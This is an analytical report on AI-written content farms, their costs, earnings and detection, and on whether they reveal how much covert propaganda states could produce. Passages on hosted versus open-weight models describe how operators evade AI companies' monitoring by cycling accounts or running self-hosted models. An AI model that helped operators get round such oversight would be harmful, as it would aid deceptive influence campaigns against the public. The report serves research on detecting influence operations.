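# What commercial AI content farms reveal about states' capacity for covert influence operations

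## AI content farms, covert influence operations and who looks for them

An AI content farm is a website, or a network of websites, that publishes large amounts of machine-written text with little human oversight, usually to earn advertising money. Many of these sites pass for news outlets. They have names like Times Business News, publish dozens of articles a day, and sometimes carry the bylines of reporters who do not exist. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites for readers and advertisers, lists a site as a content farm when detection software finds that a machine wrote a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. In March 2026 the list held 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

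### How a farm earns money

AI content farms make most of their money from advertisements. In programmatic advertising, software auctions off the empty spaces on a page almost instantly when someone opens it, and the winning advertiser has usually not picked the website or even heard of it. One visit earns very little, so the business needs many visits and text that costs next to nothing. In October 2025 a farm called News 24 published a story that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship over the half-time performer. NewsGuard found advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and several other household names alongside the story.

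Farms can also sell links. Search engines treat a link from one site to another as a mild endorsement, so a link from a site with a good reputation can raise the ranking of the site it points to, and some businesses will pay for that. Google forbids buying or selling links to change rankings. It also forbids "scaled content abuse", its term for generating many pages mainly to manipulate search results, whether a person or a machine writes them. Getting pages to rank well is called search engine optimisation (SEO), and pages that exist mainly to rank are called SEO spam.

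New websites have no reputation, so some operators buy established ones. *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026) describes how Clickout Media, a British company, bought video-game and sports news sites, replaced human writers with AI "journalists" and packed the pages with links to offshore casinos. The casinos pay for the gamblers who arrive through those links. *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that CambridgeAnalytica.org now hosts heavily plagiarised articles about privacy and pop psychology. The site once belonged to the data firm that shut down in 2018 after a scandal over harvested Facebook data.

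### What makes an influence operation covert

A covert influence operation tries to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Under the definition in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operators may be hiding where the material comes from, who sponsors it, or the fact that many apparently separate voices are working together. The material can be true, but under the framework in the Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign*, the operation is still unacceptable in a democracy if it obscures the source of the information.

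A recent example is the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the people who used ChatGPT to promote it on social media were very likely in Russia and tried hard to hide this.

Open state media differ from covert influence operations because readers can see whose view they are getting. When Xinhua, China's state news agency, publishes an article under its own name, readers can discount it accordingly. A site called Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Xinhua and Russia's Sputnik without the state attribution, so that they looked like independent Malaysian reporting. This can work even if the wording stays the same. Anthropic linked the site to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to its election-manipulation platform. When a private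 firm runs influence operations for paying clients, it is called influence for hire or influence-as-a-service.

Ordinary spam has no political aim. 404 Media found machine-written blog posts recommending eyelash-extension salons in the Kansas City area, at least one of which does not exist. The posts were there to attract search traffic. Spam can still do some damage. Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above the search results, repeated wrong information about cat cafes from the same group of blogs. Niche questions like that are often data voids, where so little reliable material exists online that a few planted pages can dominate the answers.

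Real sites are harder to sort than these examples suggest. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a Cambodia-linked network of more than 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that posed as American news outlets and published anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim material for money. A reader who saw only the pages could easily take the network for a foreign political campaign. Influence operations can also be counted as content farms. The farms that NewsGuard has identified include 358, about one in eight of the March total, that it links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers. A single site can be both, because "AI content farm" describes how somebody fills a website, while "covert influence operation" describes what they want from it and what they conceal.

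### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Spammers and propagandists can use the same language models, and how they access a model largely determines who can monitor them. Most people use a model through its developer's own service, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Every request goes to the company's computers, where automated systems and investigators can examine it, and the company can close the account. This oversight hinders operators but doesn't always stop them. A lone operator in Bangladesh who produced fabricated political news went through 29 Claude accounts, by Anthropic's count.

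The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer receives none of these users' requests, so it has nothing to inspect and no account to ban. If someone rents the model from a hosting company instead, the host may be able to see the requests, but the developer still cannot. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, warned in 2026 that a Chinese frontier model capable of running Russian-style campaigns had become freely available worldwide.

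OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, and that they combine AI with older tools. One company may therefore see only a small part of an operation, as happened with the Burke Institute. OpenAI had the institute's promotional posts in its records, but the articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. The operators had copied many of the articles from real academic work, and some of the rest read like machine translation from a Slavic language.

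### Who is in a position to notice

AI companies can sometimes catch an operation while it is still producing material and has published nothing, because people use chatbots to plan campaigns and choose targets as well as to write. Users can also be candid about who they are. Iranian propagandists who had hidden their location from Anthropic named their institutions and their own roles in conversation with Claude. But an AI company loses sight of an operation once the material is published, and then has to rely on public reporting and data from other firms.

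Platforms and search engines watch distribution. They can see which accounts share a page, which sites link to it and how much traffic it gets. Google looks for spam with automated systems and some human review, and it can push a site down the results or remove it. Waugh reported that in March 2026 Google appeared to have removed Esports Insider, one of Clickout's purchases. Google can do this without working out who owns a site or what they believe. That makes enforcement easier, but it also means that a removal tells outsiders little about whether the site was political. Advertising firms also monitor distribution. Flynn and Fischer (2026) reported in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising, found more than five times as many low-quality AI sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year before.

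Outside researchers and journalists work from what is public. They can compare texts, check whether a byline belongs to a real person, or persuade former employees to talk, as Waugh did. They normally can't see the prompts or the traffic records. Their counts also differ widely. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported one investigator's tally of more than 15,000 French AI news sites, about five times as many as on NewsGuard's entire list four months earlier. Growth cannot explain much of that gap, since NewsGuard was adding only 300 to 500 sites a month. Differences in how they defined such sites and where they searched probably explain more of it.

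These groups also depend on each other. Anthropic first identified a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. An SEO specialist told Waugh that Google typically acts quickly once the press exposes a site. So when two observers report the same operation, one may have learned of it from the other.

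Finding an operation is also different from attributing it, which means establishing who ran it or paid for it. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles, and it found no evidence that any government had directed them. This partial attribution is a fairly good result by the standards of the field.

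The detection rate is the share of existing operations that someone finds, and the unseen share is the rest. Nobody can calculate either figure from a list of discoveries alone, because that also requires knowing how many operations were missed. Before AI companies had begun publishing regular disclosures, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) acknowledged that some operations escape detection and that, even for the known ones, researchers have a limited view of what users did after seeing the material.

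### The Breakout Scale

When AI companies disclose an operation, they usually rate how far it spread on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, proposed the scale in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* so that investigators could compare operations using evidence available from the moment a post appears. The lower categories depend on how many platforms and communities the content has reached, and the upper ones on who picks it up and what happens as a result.

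| Category | How far the content has travelled |
|---|---|
| One | It spreads within one community on one platform. |
| Two | It spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform. |
| Three | It spreads on several social media platforms and reaches several communities. |
| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it. |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it. |
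| Six | It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. |

An operation's rating depends little on how much it publishes. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic placed it in Category Two because it found no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its content every day. OpenAI placed a cluster of accounts that never got beyond a single platform in Category One, and the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. It gave its first Category Five rating to a Russian operation that ran a front think tank in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*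 (2026).

The scale deliberately leaves out persuasion. As Brookings explained when it interviewed Nimmo, an analyst can use it without measuring any change in the behaviour of the people targeted. That makes it practical, but it also means a high rating is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects that the scale suits operations meant to go viral and misjudges those that do not need a wide audience, such as fake personas that slowly build relationships inside a community. The scale is also awkward to apply to content farms, because none of its six definitions mentions search results or chatbot answers,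 where a farm may be trying to appear.

### What small firms might reveal about governments

Three brothers run a company that buys news sites and fills them with AI articles, and they say it gets 50 million page views a month (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*). One entrepreneur in Serbia operates more than 2,000 such sites, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. Governments have far more money than these small firms and can use the same tools, so a content farm's output may give a lower bound on a state's capacity, which is how much content it could publish in a given time with its money, tools and staff. It is much less clear that this output is evidence of a state's use, which is how much it does publish covertly, or of its reach, which is how many real people, search results or chatbot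 answers that content gets to.

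## The argument from spam to states, premise by premise

The argument from commercial spam to state propaganda predates ChatGPT. In 2019 Jeff Allen, then at Facebook, wrote an internal report on troll farms in Kosovo and Macedonia that ran large pages aimed at Americans. Their biggest page for Black Americans reached 30 million US users a month. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation behind many covert accounts in the 2016 US election, had used the same tactics on the same groups. Allen concluded that "we should not at all be surprised" if the IRA turned out to have large audiences there too. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) quotes the passage.

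Besides the resemblance, Allen reported signs that the troll farms had been in contact with the IRA. MIT Technology Review, which published the report's findings, also cited a BuzzFeed News report that an indicted IRA member had visited Macedonia.

Later writers took the same step with language models. An anonymous developer known as Nea Paw spent about $400 on CounterCloud, an experiment that used AI tools to write articles and tweets against Russian messaging. In a Wired story reprinted by the Dhaka Tribune, Paw presented the experiment as evidence that sophisticated state-backed propaganda is now much easier for anyone to produce.

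### The six steps

Neither Allen nor Paw spelled out the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction, with machine-written pages in place of Allen's Facebook audiences.

| Step | Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small commercial operators publish at least *f* pages a month with language models. | Farms' output, costs and earnings |
| 2 | A state has at least the same money, tools and skill. | Government spending on similar content, and the firms governments hire |
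| 3 | So the state's capacity, *C*, is at least *f*. | None of its own, since it follows from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | States want what mass-produced text provides. | Research on whether volume wins readers, search rankings, chatbot answers or changes of opinion |
| 5 | So the state's use, *U*, is also large. | Operations that AI companies and researchers have traced to states |
| 6 | Little of this use gets reported, so much of it goes unseen. | Platform takedowns, tests of AI-text detectors and estimates of the detection rate |

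Step 1 is easy to support. For The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), a reporter with no expertise took two days to launch a local news site that could publish thousands of articles a day. 404 Media paid a freelancer to build a similar site and published dozens of articles in a week. Only 404 Media's figure counts articles actually published. For *f*, counts of published pages from farms that have run for months are better than either figure, because they show that the operator could also keep the sites running and pay the bills.

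Step 2 is true of most governments, and a government without skilled staff can hire some. Secrecy is the doubtful part. If a journalist exposes a content farm, the owner loses some income and can start another site. A government that is exposed risks sanctions or a diplomatic row, so it may take precautions that a spammer wouldn't, and these take time. *f* is therefore a safe minimum for what a state could publish if it didn't mind getting caught, and a slightly less safe one for what it could publish covertly. Farms are cheap enough that most governments could pay for many extra precautions, so step 3 probably still holds.

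### Why a minimum for capacity gives no minimum for use

Measured in pages a month, the quantities are related in three ways:

- *C* ≥ *f*. This is step 3.
- 0 ≤ *U* ≤ *C*. A state cannot publish more than it is able to, and it may publish nothing.
- *O* = *d* × *U*. *O* is the covert output that someone has found and correctly attributed to the state, and *d* is the detection rate, taken here as a share of pages. A page that someone finds but cannot attribute counts as missed.

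The first two relations set no minimum for *U*. If spammers publish more, *f* rises and so does the lowest possible value of *C*, but *U* can still be zero. The only minimum comes from the third relation, where *U* must be at least *O* because *d* cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a content farm publishes 100,000 pages a month and researchers have attributed 2,000 covert pages a month to a government. The government could then publish at least 100,000 pages a month. Estimating how many it actually publishes requires knowing what share of its covert pages researchers detect, which nobody knows.

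| Detection rate (*d*) | Use (*U* = *O* ÷ *d*) | Unseen pages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| 2% | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 198,000 |

This calculation doesn't use the farm's 100,000 pages, so every row would stay the same if the farm doubled its output. The bottom row is possible because the farm sets a minimum for the government's capacity but no maximum.

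Steps 4 and 5 add a motive to get from capacity to use. But a government that wants attention or influence may prefer to get it another way, such as through its own broadcasters. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) argues that fake news sites probably won't be a major part of AI propaganda, because people who want to manipulate opinion with AI have already found much more effective methods.

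A weaker, probabilistic version of the argument seems right. Content farms show that mass publishing has become cheap, and people tend to do more of something when it gets cheaper, so the existence of farms should raise anyone's estimate of *U* at least a little. How much it should rise depends on how often actors who could publish at a farm's scale do so, and some known actors publish far less. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes The Wire by Acutus, an American site with a fully automated system for drafting stories, reviewing them and requesting quotes. It had published 94 articles since late December, few enough for a person to have written by hand.

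The known state-linked operations have also been smaller than the biggest farms. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy 2025), a review of AI-enabled influence operations for the research firm Graphika, reports that the Russia-linked operation CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025. One entrepreneur in Serbia runs about ten times as many, though CopyCop may have other sites that nobody has found. The review also discusses leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that claims to use AI to profile people and send them tailored messages in large-scale operations. The papers are evidence of ambition, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had not seen "compelling evidence" of such a campaign.

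Step 6 treats the shortage of reports as a sign of poor detection, but it could equally mean that there is little to find. In the example, 2,000 attributed pages are compatible with every row of the table. Anyone who picks the bottom row needs another reason for doing so, and the argument is circular if that reason is that states must be publishing a lot.

An operation can also go unreported after someone detects it. Meta publicly discloses the networks it removes for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for organised political manipulation that relies on fake accounts. It often does not disclose the other deceptive networks it removes, according to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

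### How Allen's prediction turned out

The same study allows a rough test of what Allen expected of the IRA. Appel and colleagues used Meta's records to count the American adults who had posts from deceptive networks on their screens in the months around the 2020 election. Their data cover 49 networks that Meta removed. The 36 financially motivated networks reached 27.7 million Facebook users, and the 13 political ones reached 15.3 million. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA, accounted for most of the political audience, reaching 13.4 million people. The two networks that Meta attributed to the IRA reached a total of about 17,000 people on Facebook and Instagram.

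So Allen was right about the commercial operators and apparently wrong about the IRA, although Meta may have missed a larger IRA network. The agency had been capable of more. Its posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users over two years around the 2016 election, though that is an estimate of potential exposure and the 2020 figures are counts of actual views. Facebook was looking for the IRA by 2020, which probably explains part of the fall in its audience. A commercial network's audience is a poor guide to a state's if the platform is looking harder for the state's accounts than for the spammers'.

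The study also shows that reach depends only loosely on output. A network called Truthmedia, which wrote mainly in Chinese, made 15,273 Facebook posts and reached about 2 million American users. A group in Kosovo reached 10.5 million with 771 posts, because unaffiliated Facebook users reshared them. Rally Forge reached 1.3 million people directly and 13 million through other people's reshares. Reach is therefore a third quantity, measured in people instead of pages, and can't be calculated from *U*, let alone from *f*.

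Appel and colleagues call their overall total of 37 million Facebook users a likely lower bound, partly because Meta may not have detected every network. Like *O*, their figure is a minimum based on networks that somebody found.

### The survival version

The second version of the argument is that many content farms stay online for months, so a state network that looked the same from the outside could too. This version is more promising because it bears on the detection rate, which was missing from the example above.

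The main objection is that a page can stay online after someone has noticed it, so its survival doesn't show that it went undetected. When MIT Technology Review checked in 2021, five of the troll-farm pages that Allen had described to Facebook about two years earlier were still active. According to Salon, a Facebook spokesperson said that the company had already been investigating these topics when Allen wrote the report.

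How long pages survive mostly measures how often someone removes them. If a platform removes 10% of a group of pages in a year, it must have noticed at least those, but it may also have noticed the rest and decided that they broke no rule or were not worth the effort. A website's survival is even weaker evidence that it went unnoticed, because often nobody is responsible for taking websites down. NewsGuard cannot shut down any of the farms it lists, and a site that Google drops from its results stays online.

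The survival version also assumes that platforms would treat a state network the same way as a farm, but they might treat it more harshly. In 2020 Meta had a dedicated policy against political manipulation networks, while the study drew its financially motivated networks from the work of an informal task force. An ordinary spam sweep might also remove a state network that closely resembled a farm.

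That last possibility saves part of the argument. If a platform removed a state network as spam, nobody would attribute it to a state, and it would never become part of *O*. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether a network is after money or influence. The two kinds of network also covered similar topics. Politics and social issues made up 65% of what the political networks posted on Facebook and 32% of what the financially motivated ones posted. Platforms may therefore have already recorded some state operations as spam. Finding out how many depends on attribution, and the lifespan of content farms does not help with that.

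### Four hard cases

A rich government might be able to run a thousand content farms but prefer to pay human writers. Its capacity for machine-written text would be far above *f* and its use would be zero, so steps 1 to 4 can all be true while step 5 is false. It would probably choose human writers for some reason other than cost, perhaps because they write better articles. In Micah Musser's model of propagandists' costs for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people still review everything the machine writes. Higher wages therefore make both methods more expensive, and a language model becomes cheaper once about a quarter of its output is usable. Before ChatGPT, PeaceData, one of the IRA's two networks in 2020, had already recruited real journalists to write for it. Researchers who searched only for machine-written text would miss everything a government published this way.

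A sanctioned government may be unable to get accounts with the leading American AI companies and have to run open-weight models on its own computers. If the farm that supplied *f* used a better hosted model, the government does not have the same tools, and step 2 is false as it stands. Taking *f* from a farm that uses open-weight models would fix this, and the figure would probably not drop much, because farm articles don't require the best model available. In CSET's analysis, a decent model that is cheap to adapt almost always costs a propagandist less overall than a much larger one trained from scratch, even for a state. The analysis dates from the early days of ChatGPT, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

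The sanctioned government matters more for detection than for capacity. AI companies would have no record of its work, so their disclosures could not show how much it published. Other governments might also choose to avoid monitored services. Musser estimated that a roughly 1% chance of detection per output could be enough to make propagandists switch from a monitored service to a model they run themselves.

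A farm that nobody reads is as good a guide to capacity as any other farm, because its pages still exist. It is no guide to reach, and it probably won't earn enough to last unless it sells links. A state operation doesn't need to earn money, so it can keep publishing without readers for as long as it has a budget. Even a popular farm is therefore weak evidence that a state network of the same size has readers.

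The operations that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed fit this pattern. AI had made them faster and larger, but their content was still poor and they got little engagement from real people. Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, had produced more than 4,500 videos and collected 120 million views, but some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also warn that such material could contaminate language models even if no one reads it.

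The last case is a firm that sells to both advertisers and governments. It gives step 2 its strongest support, because a government can rent the capacity that produced *f*. But *f* and *U* then overlap, since some of the firm's pages are the government's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm publishes 50,000 pages a month, 2,000 of them for a foreign ministry. An analyst who classes the whole network as commercial will record no state activity, and one who classes it as a state operation will record 50,000 pages, 25 times the true figure. With the second classification, *O* is larger than *U*, so even the one minimum that seemed secure is wrong. That minimum holds only if analysts attribute each page to the right client.

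Firms like this seem to exist. After OpenAI exposed an operation it called Sneer Review, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found accounts on X using the same methods to argue for and against China, for Russia, and for India's ruling party. They concluded that a commercial operator was probably serving several clients at once. They also cite research that linked Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates Western news outlets, to a Moscow marketing company called Argon Labs. Appel and colleagues think it conceivable that people who build accounts for profit later sell them for political use. If so, an account could pass from a spammer to a state with no visible change on the day of the sale.

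## What an AI content farm costs to run and what it earns

Small operators use language models to publish very large numbers of pages, which they can only do if each page costs very little. Unusually direct evidence of the cost emerged in early 2026, when the advertising-measurement firm DoubleVerify found a network of more than 200 websites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs but carried the same machine-written articles. The operators had carelessly left the code of their publishing system visible on the sites. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) named the network AutoBait in *DV Exclusive* and used the code to work out what an article cost.

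### The price of a page

AutoBait's articles are slideshows. For each slide, the system generates a short text and pays four cents for an AI-generated picture. The longest articles have 56 slides, so their pictures cost $2.24, which is the basis for the estimate of "less than $2.25" a page. Each slide can hold eight advertisements, so the longest pages have room for 448, and new ones load every few seconds. The network has shown tens of millions of advertisements in total.

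The $2.25 figure is too high for most pages, since the pictures for a ten-slide article cost only 40 cents. But it leaves out the cost of the text, hosting, web addresses and attracting visitors. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reports that many of the addresses had belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse. One had been connected with a financial blogger who died. Old addresses already attract some visitors, so the operators may have recovered what they spent on them by advertising less.

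Generating the text accounts for very little of a content farm's costs. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, reported that OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token for GPT-4, then its most powerful model. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so an 800-word article cost a little under seven cents. GPT-3.5, an older model that could already write a passable article, was 30 times cheaper.

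AutoBait is good evidence about what a content farm costs but rather poor evidence about how much one publishes. Nagornov and colleagues write that a small team can run hundreds of sites with dozens of new articles a day on each, and also that such a network can produce tens of thousands of pages a month. These figures don't quite agree, since two dozen articles a day on each of 200 sites would make 144,000 a month. Both are estimates of what such a network could publish, not counts of what AutoBait did publish.

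### How many views repay it

A page that costs *c* dollars and earns *r* dollars in advertising per 1,000 views breaks even after 1,000 × *c* ÷ *r* views. At $2.25 a page and an assumed $5 per 1,000 views, it breaks even after 450 views.

The $5 is only a round number, but an estimate from DoubleVerify allows a rough check. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes several networks of "made for advertising" (MFA) sites, which exist mainly to show advertisements and attract visitors with promotions for AI companions. The networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and DoubleVerify estimated that one network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

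Suppose that means $100,000 to $300,000, and that this one network received all 24 million of the year's visits. It would then have earned about $4.20 to $12.50 per 1,000 visits. The network presumably received only some of those visits, which would make the true rate higher, but visitors often open several pages, which makes the rate per page view lower. So $5 is probably the right order of magnitude, but it is not reliable as a more precise estimate.

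| Page | Cost | Views needed at $4.20 per 1,000 | At $5 | At $12.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest AutoBait slideshow | $2.25 | 536 | 450 | 180 |
| Ten-slide version | $0.40 | 95 | 80 | 32 |
| Text only, at GPT-4's 2023 price | $0.07 | 17 | 14 | 6 |

Even in the table's worst case, a page needs only a few hundred views to break even, provided those views are free. The companion networks buy their visitors through advertising, and if an operator pays *t* dollars for every 1,000 visitors, the page needs 1,000 × *c* ÷ (*r* − *t*) views. With *r* at $5 and *t* at $3, the slideshow needs 1,125 views instead of 450. If *t* reaches $5, the page never breaks even, however cheap it was to make. A farm's profit therefore depends much more on where its readers come from than on what its articles cost.

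### What farms actually earn

Most of what is publicly known about earnings comes from Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist who tracks AI news sites for the French technology publication Next. Many of these sites try to get their articles into Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles that Google shows on Android phones and in its apps. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) reports that Manach believes at least two site owners have become millionaires. A year later, Manach told Jordaan that two publishers had earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site on Discover.

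Audience figures make the first of these claims plausible. Médiamétrie, which measures French media audiences, tracks the browsing of 20,000 volunteers. In 2025 it examined a group of AI news sites that Manach had identified among those Discover recommended most. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) puts the sites' combined traffic at about 4.36 million page views a day in October. At $5 per 1,000 views, the 186 sites would earn roughly $8 million a year, or an average of $43,000 each.

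Few sites earned the average, though. Of the sites, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, while 3% had more than 2 million. The largest publisher's sites reached 7.3 million of the group's 15.7 million monthly visitors. If that publisher received even a quarter of the page views, it earned about $2 million a year before costs, and more if it also sold links.

The figure of $2 million in three months is harder to believe. At the same rate, it would take 400 million views, or about 4.4 million a day, as many as all the measured French sites received together. The figure could be right if advertisers paid far more than $5 per thousand views for this site's English-speaking readers, which is possible, or if the site was extraordinarily popular.

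Some operators earn more by showing each visitor more advertisements. HUMAN Security, another firm that investigates advertising fraud, found a case it named Pushpaganda, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in April. Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues describe in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* how the operators filled 113 domains with sensational machine-written stories about subjects such as tax payments and implausibly good cheap phones, and got them into people's Discover feeds. Visitors who agreed to receive notifications then got fake alerts about arrest warrants or missed calls from "Mom", and tapping on one opened another of the operators' sites. On some sites, background tabs kept moving from page to page, loading new advertisements that nobody saw.

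HUMAN counted about 240 million bid requests from these domains in the busiest week. A bid request is a message offering an ad space for auction, so one visitor can generate many, and not every request ends in a sale. The average of 2.1 million per domain therefore mostly reflects how many bid requests the operators generated per visitor. It doesn't measure how many articles they published, so Pushpaganda adds little to the estimate of *f*, the number of pages a small commercial operator publishes in a month.

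DoubleVerify and HUMAN both sell fraud detection and end their reports by recommending their own products, so both companies have a reason to make the problem look large. DoubleVerify has also faced a class action over what it told investors about how well it detects bots, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, although the suit makes no claims about AutoBait. The simpler facts in the reports are probably reliable. The figures for AutoBait's costs come from the operators' own code, and Google confirmed to HUMAN that it had deployed a fix after receiving the list of Pushpaganda domains. Estimates of such networks' earnings deserve more suspicion.

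### How many farms there are and how much they publish

NewsGuard and Manach keep the two best-known counts.

| Date | NewsGuard (many languages) | Manach (mostly French) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 49 | |
| Early 2024 | | About 70 |
| February 2025 | | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | | More than 4,000 |
| December 2025 | | 8,900 |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | |
| July 2026 | 3,749 | More than 15,000 |

NewsGuard's count of AI content farms rose from 49 to over 3,000 partly because NewsGuard got better at finding them. For the first count, its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce and then checked the sites they found, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains. That method finds only sites whose operators publish a chatbot's stock phrases without noticing. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites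 in 16 languages* reports a later count of 966. By 2026 NewsGuard was using detection software from Pangram Labs to flag sites, and analysts removed the false positives.

The July total is only 743 higher than the March one, or fewer than 200 new sites a month, compared with the 300 to 500 NewsGuard reported in March. Growth may have slowed, or the total Jordaan published in mid-July may already have been a couple of months old. NewsGuard licenses its list to advertisers and AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject too.

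Manach looks for journalists who don't exist or who publish at an impossible rate, and he checks who owns a site and what else they own. He doesn't use automatic detectors because he finds they produce too many false positives and false negatives. When he identifies one owner, he may add dozens of sites to his list at once, so the total rises in jumps that depend on his own progress as well as on spammers' activity. He keeps the full list secret to make the sites easier to track, so outsiders cannot check most of it.

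The number of operators is far smaller than either total. Fewer than 300 publishers launched over three quarters of the sites on Manach's list, and most of these publishers are one person or a very small firm. About 100 manage networks of more than 20 sites, and a few have more than 100 sites. Manach also mentions networks of over 10,000 sites, which exist mainly to sell links. If his list includes all of one such network, a single operator accounts for most of the list. The 2,000 sites claimed for the Serbian entrepreneur in 2024 no longer look exceptional.

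Estimating *f* requires counts of articles rather than sites, and Manach has supplied a few. He has seen a single byline on 500 articles a day, many of them versions of the same story. More than 40 French media companies made a legal complaint about one site that was plagiarising about 6,000 articles a day. These rates amount to 15,000 and 180,000 articles a month, so the hypothetical farm in the earlier example, with 100,000 pages a month, was realistic.

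A farm publishing 6,000 articles a day would spend $13,500 a day if each one cost as much as AutoBait's longest slideshow. Plain text would cost about $400 a day at GPT-4's 2023 price and about $14 with GPT-3.5. The highest output therefore probably comes from farms that publish plain text with few or no original pictures. A cautious value for *f* is 15,000 pages a month, and a bold one is 180,000. The larger figure includes many articles rewritten or translated from other people's work, but a propagandist can copy articles too.

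### What keeps a farm from growing

Google is the main obstacle for AI content farms because it is their main source of readers. In Médiamétrie's data, people had been on a Google site immediately before 77% of their visits to the AI news sites, and on one of Meta's services before another 10%. A farm therefore loses most of its income if Google stops sending it readers.

Google acts against farms, but unevenly. In the summer of 2025, a spokesman told Waugh that its systems keep search results 99% free of spam and keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. By Manach's count, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites Discover recommended most that summer were AI-generated. Both statements can be true, because Google may block an enormous number of bad sites and still recommend a couple of hundred that get through.

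Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article by Next, reports that Google dropped nine of the biggest AI-generated news sites from Discover overnight in early November. They had supplied about 2% of the articles that Discover showed in France. In an email to one publisher, Google cited large-scale content abuse and repeated or flagrant breaches of its spam rules. Three of the sites belonged to Reworld Media, a large magazine group, and five to a subcontractor of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes. These were established businesses with something to lose, and they can ask Google to reconsider only after they thoroughly overhaul their content.

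Advertisers can also cut off a farm's income. NewsGuard's list works with the major systems for buying advertisements, so a company can exclude every site on it, and DoubleVerify sells a similar filter. Many companies evidently don't use these filters, since NewsGuard once found 141 well-known brands advertising on such sites within two months. PPC Land cites an estimate from the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, that around 15% of advertising spending reaches made-for-advertising sites. That estimate predates the recent boom and includes sites with human writers, but it suggests the exclusions had not worked very well.

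Farms also compete with one another. When 404 Media built its own automated news site, the reporter found that an industry of middlemen had been trying to game Google for more than a decade. In France, early adopters sold YouTube tutorials on getting AI articles into Google Discover, which brought in more competitors. Some operators told Manach that the market was now overcrowded and that they were moving into other countries.

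Waugh reports that operators who get caught often move to a new web address. A new address costs little, but replacing the traffic to 200 sites is much harder than replacing the sites themselves. Publicity can stop even a large business. The three brothers' company, which claimed 50 million page views a month, would have earned about $250,000 a month at $5 per 1,000 views. Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company stopped publishing in September after their investigation, at least for the time being.

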